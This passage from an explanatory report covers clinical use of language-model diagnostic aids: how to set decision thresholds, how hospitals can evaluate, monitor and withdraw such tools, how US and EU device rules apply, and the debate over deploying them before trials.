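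The doctor will also overlook some facts, so the true losses may be larger. A language model can help count but cannot replace the doctor, because a model that could reliably recognise every relevant fact could do the search itself.

### When a disease is likely enough to act on

Even with all the facts, a doctor has to decide how unlikely a disease must be before it is not worth testing for. The answer depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability of disease, acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit to patients who have it exceeds the expected harm to those who do not:

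p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

Rearranging this gives the threshold, written p*, which Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, trace to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1980:

p* = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Suppose a hospital's doctors judge that the benefit of scanning a patient who has a pulmonary embolism is 49 times the harm of scanning one who doesn't. The threshold for a scan is then 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2 per cent. The patient in the blood-test example had a 10 per cent probability of a clot before the test, which was enough to justify a scan, but only 1.4 per cent after a negative result, so he would no longer need one. If the doctors valued the benefit at 99 times the harm, the threshold would be 1 per cent and he would still need the scan. For a mild disease with a ratio of 4 to 1, the threshold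 is 20 per cent.

These thresholds apply to ordering a test, not to listing a disease, which usually costs less.

Stating in the prompt how serious each kind of error is may not make a model weigh them correctly. Liu and colleagues gave four open models the details of 768 women and asked whether each woman had a high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts stated, in three wordings, how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. A model that used this correctly would call more women high-risk as the stated severity of a missed case rose, and fewer as that of a false alarm rose. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both this test and a check that the responses followed the order of severity.

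From the models' internal activity, the researchers could separate women with and without diabetes about as well as conventional statistical software does. The models had difficulty turning risk and cost into a decision. All four models are old and the task had only two possible answers, so current models may do better on a differential diagnosis. Until someone shows that they do, a hospital should set its thresholds in ordinary software or written policy, and test how rewording the prompt changes the model's answers.

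Applying a threshold also requires a probability estimate, and local data can provide a better one than the model's own percentages. If three of 200 "unlikely but dangerous" entries from a tool are confirmed, the observed rate is 1.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent, so the hospital would need many more entries to tell whether the true rate was above 2 per cent.

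### Testing before launch

Published results come from a few hospitals and often from older models, so each hospital needs its own evaluation. The procedure here is inferred from the strengths and weaknesses of earlier studies, and no trial has compared it with a simpler one.

The tool should first run on consecutive patients, with its answers hidden from clinicians. These include patients with trivial complaints and patients who go home without a diagnosis, and most tests have left out both groups. The software should save each answer with the time and the exact input, so that nobody judges it against facts that arrived afterwards.

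Hiding all output from the treating team is hard to defend when the tool flags a dangerous disease that the team has missed. A tool running silently in Kenya logged several red alerts for a young adult who later died. One doctor outside the treating team should therefore review the cannot-miss entries the same day and call the ward if necessary. Patients who prompt a call still count in the results, but the hospital should report them separately because the call may have changed their diagnosis.

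Once the final diagnoses are known, at least two doctors should grade the model's answers. They should first see only disease names, mixed with lists in the same format from the hospital's own doctors, so that they cannot tell which came from the model. They then need to read the full answers, without blinding, to tell redundant entries from useful warnings. Some of the graders should have examined the patients, since doctors who read only the notes may judge advice more generously.

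| What to count | Rule |
|---|---|
| Redundant entries | The disease is already confirmed, and the answer adds no change, complication or new consequence |
| Irrelevant entries | The record contains good evidence against the disease, or nothing supports it and missing it would do little harm |
| Missed links | The findings that point to the final diagnosis were in the record, but the disease is not on the list |
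| Missed cannot-miss diagnoses | The patient had a dangerous disease that the list left out |
| Extra tests | A doctor shown the list would order a test that the team had not ordered |

The hospital should break down every count by age, sex, first language and number of past diagnoses. This requires more patients than the overall result does. If 10 per cent of 300 patients have a missed link, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. For a group of 50 patients it is 8.3 points, so the tool could miss links twice as often in that group without anyone being able to tell.

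Consecutive patients will include very few with rare genetic diseases, so the hospital can add past patients with these diseases whose diagnosis is now certain, cut off each record before the date of diagnosis, and report their results separately.

Running the tool without showing its output to doctors cannot reveal whether they would follow the advice, ignore it or order more tests because of it. The next trial should give the tool to a random half of the clinicians and compare tests ordered, time to diagnosis and patients' recovery between the two groups. Randomising clinicians is better than randomising patients, because a doctor who uses the tool for some patients may apply what they learn from it to patients in the comparison group.

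### Monitoring, updates and withdrawal

After launch, doctors should keep grading a random sample of answers every month. Complaints are a poor substitute, partly because doctors can't report an omission they haven't noticed.

Many products run on another company's language model, which can change while the product keeps its name. Contracts should therefore require notice of every update, and the software should log which model version produced each answer. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on contractual and technical ways to detect such changes, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also proposed letting model developers voluntarily file information about their models with it, which device makers could then cite.

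Before switching to a new version, the hospital should run both versions on the same stored cases and compare them patient by patient. Suppose that, on 200 cases, the new version finds 12 diagnoses the old one missed and misses 10 the old one found. The total rises by two, but the results have changed for 22 patients, and a doctor should read all ten cases with new misses. If several are cannot-miss diagnoses, the update may be worse despite its higher score. The hospital should also add new cases to the set regularly, and it must keep the answers out of any data the developer could use for training.

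The hospital should write down its grounds for withdrawal before launch, when nobody yet has a stake in keeping the tool. Reasonable ones are:

- The tool's advice contributes to a death or serious injury, in which case the hospital suspends it until reviewers understand the cause.
- Missed cannot-miss diagnoses exceed the agreed limit.
- Tests increase, but confirmed diagnoses do not.
- Results for one group of patients are clearly worse, in which case the hospital withdraws the tool for that group.
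- The developer changes the model without notice or cannot identify the version in use.

People disagree about who should do this work. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but said this is "not always happening". Owens also expects hospitals to vet the tools they buy.

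Developers are better placed to test a new version of a model on thousands of cases, but they cannot see how it performs on one hospital's notes, so hospitals have to test that themselves. A small clinic without the staff to do this could share an evaluation with others that use the same record system.

### When US law treats the software as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

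1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

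The FDA's current interpretation is the guidance it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. It replaces a 2022 version that critics accused of adding conditions not found in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers where the agency intends to act:

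| Function | Position under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Lists possible diagnoses for a clinician from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Does the same, but gives a single diagnosis when alternatives are highly improbable | Fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Analyses a scan, a heart tracing or a file of genetic variants | Device |
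| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Gives recommendations to patients or carers | Device |

The second row is new. The FDA also stopped counting urgency under the third criterion but still counts it under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two of the agency's officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). A clinician in a hurry has too little time to review the reasons for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. A model that advises on urgent decisions at triage would therefore probably count as a device, although triage is where o1 clearly outperformed the doctors in the emergency department experiment.

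The breathless man's table of variants would probably have the same effect, because the FDA counts even a filtered set of variants as a pattern. The FDA can treat a specific mutation result as ordinary medical information when a clinician enters it from an authorised test, as in its example of choosing lung cancer drugs. Hospitals cannot assume this example also covers a tool that uses a GLA result to suggest Fabry disease.

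The fourth criterion, that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, may be the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends a plain description of how the developer built and validated the software, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. A developer who builds a product on a general model may be unable to describe that model's training data in such detail. Developers can make the basis reviewable in other ways, but a fluent explanation from the model is not enough if it does not reflect how the model produced its answer.

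The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, but none that uses generative AI, MedTech Dive reported after the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026. The paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes rating risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It is not guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

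### The European Union's two sets of rules

In the EU, software whose maker intends it for diagnosis is a medical device. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, as quoted by the Johner Institute, places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require an assessment by an independent body. The EU has no general exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a doctor can review, so a tool exempt from device rules in the US may still need certification in the EU.

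The device rules already apply, and a developer of a general diagnostic tool may struggle to justify class IIa because a missed heart attack can kill. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), from the MDCG, a group representing the member states, helps developers choose a class but is not legally binding.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

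| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, including medical devices |

The first date comes from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the other two from a summary by the European Parliament. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) confirms that medical technology is in the last group and remains subject to both laws. That could change, because the Commission has proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

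### Deploy now or wait for trials?

Supporters of early use point out that doctors miss or delay many diagnoses, which harms patients, that models often name diseases doctors overlook, and that a second opinion from a model costs little. They argue that each year spent waiting for trials leads to deaths that a reminder could have prevented. Doctors also use search engines and reference works, although no one had to show in a trial that these save lives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include companies that would sell diagnostic models, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

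Those who want prospective trials before deployment reply that a correct list of diagnoses is not the same as better care, a distinction Adam Rodman drew about the emergency department experiment. Wrong advice and long lists can also do harm. A tool is hard to remove once doctors use it routinely, and once every doctor has it, no group without it is left for comparison.

The best evidence on patients comes from the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Most of the estimated range for the tool's effect on treatment failure indicates a benefit, which gives some support to the case for early use. But the range also includes no effect, and most of the treatment failures were probably not deaths. The claim that withholding second opinions leads to deaths is therefore plausible but unproven.

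The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. This would work for harms that monitoring can detect, such as a rise in unnecessary scans, but it would work badly for omissions, which are found only if someone reads the record. Owens told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be, so the FDA would currently be relying more on the weaker of the two checks.

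A randomised launch removes much of the conflict between giving patients the tool early and testing it. Half of the clinicians get the tool immediately and the other half serve as the comparison group, so patients lose at most about half of any benefit while the trial runs. A single hospital would have too few patients to detect a modest reduction in deaths, so requiring proof of one before any use would be unrealistic. Hospitals could instead judge their own launches by time to diagnosis, extra tests and treatment failure, and pool their data on deaths.

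A tool that has passed a local evaluation is ready to be launched as an optional second opinion in non-urgent care. Tools that inform urgent decisions, or give patients advice that no doctor reviews, need stronger evidence first, because their mistakes may not be caught in time. The decision is hardest for clinics with few doctors. Their staff may gain the most from a second opinion and be least able to recognise a bad one, but waiting for that evidence also does the most harm there. A shortage of doctors need not rule out a proper test, since the Kenyan clinics enrolled thousands of patients in a randomised trial within months.
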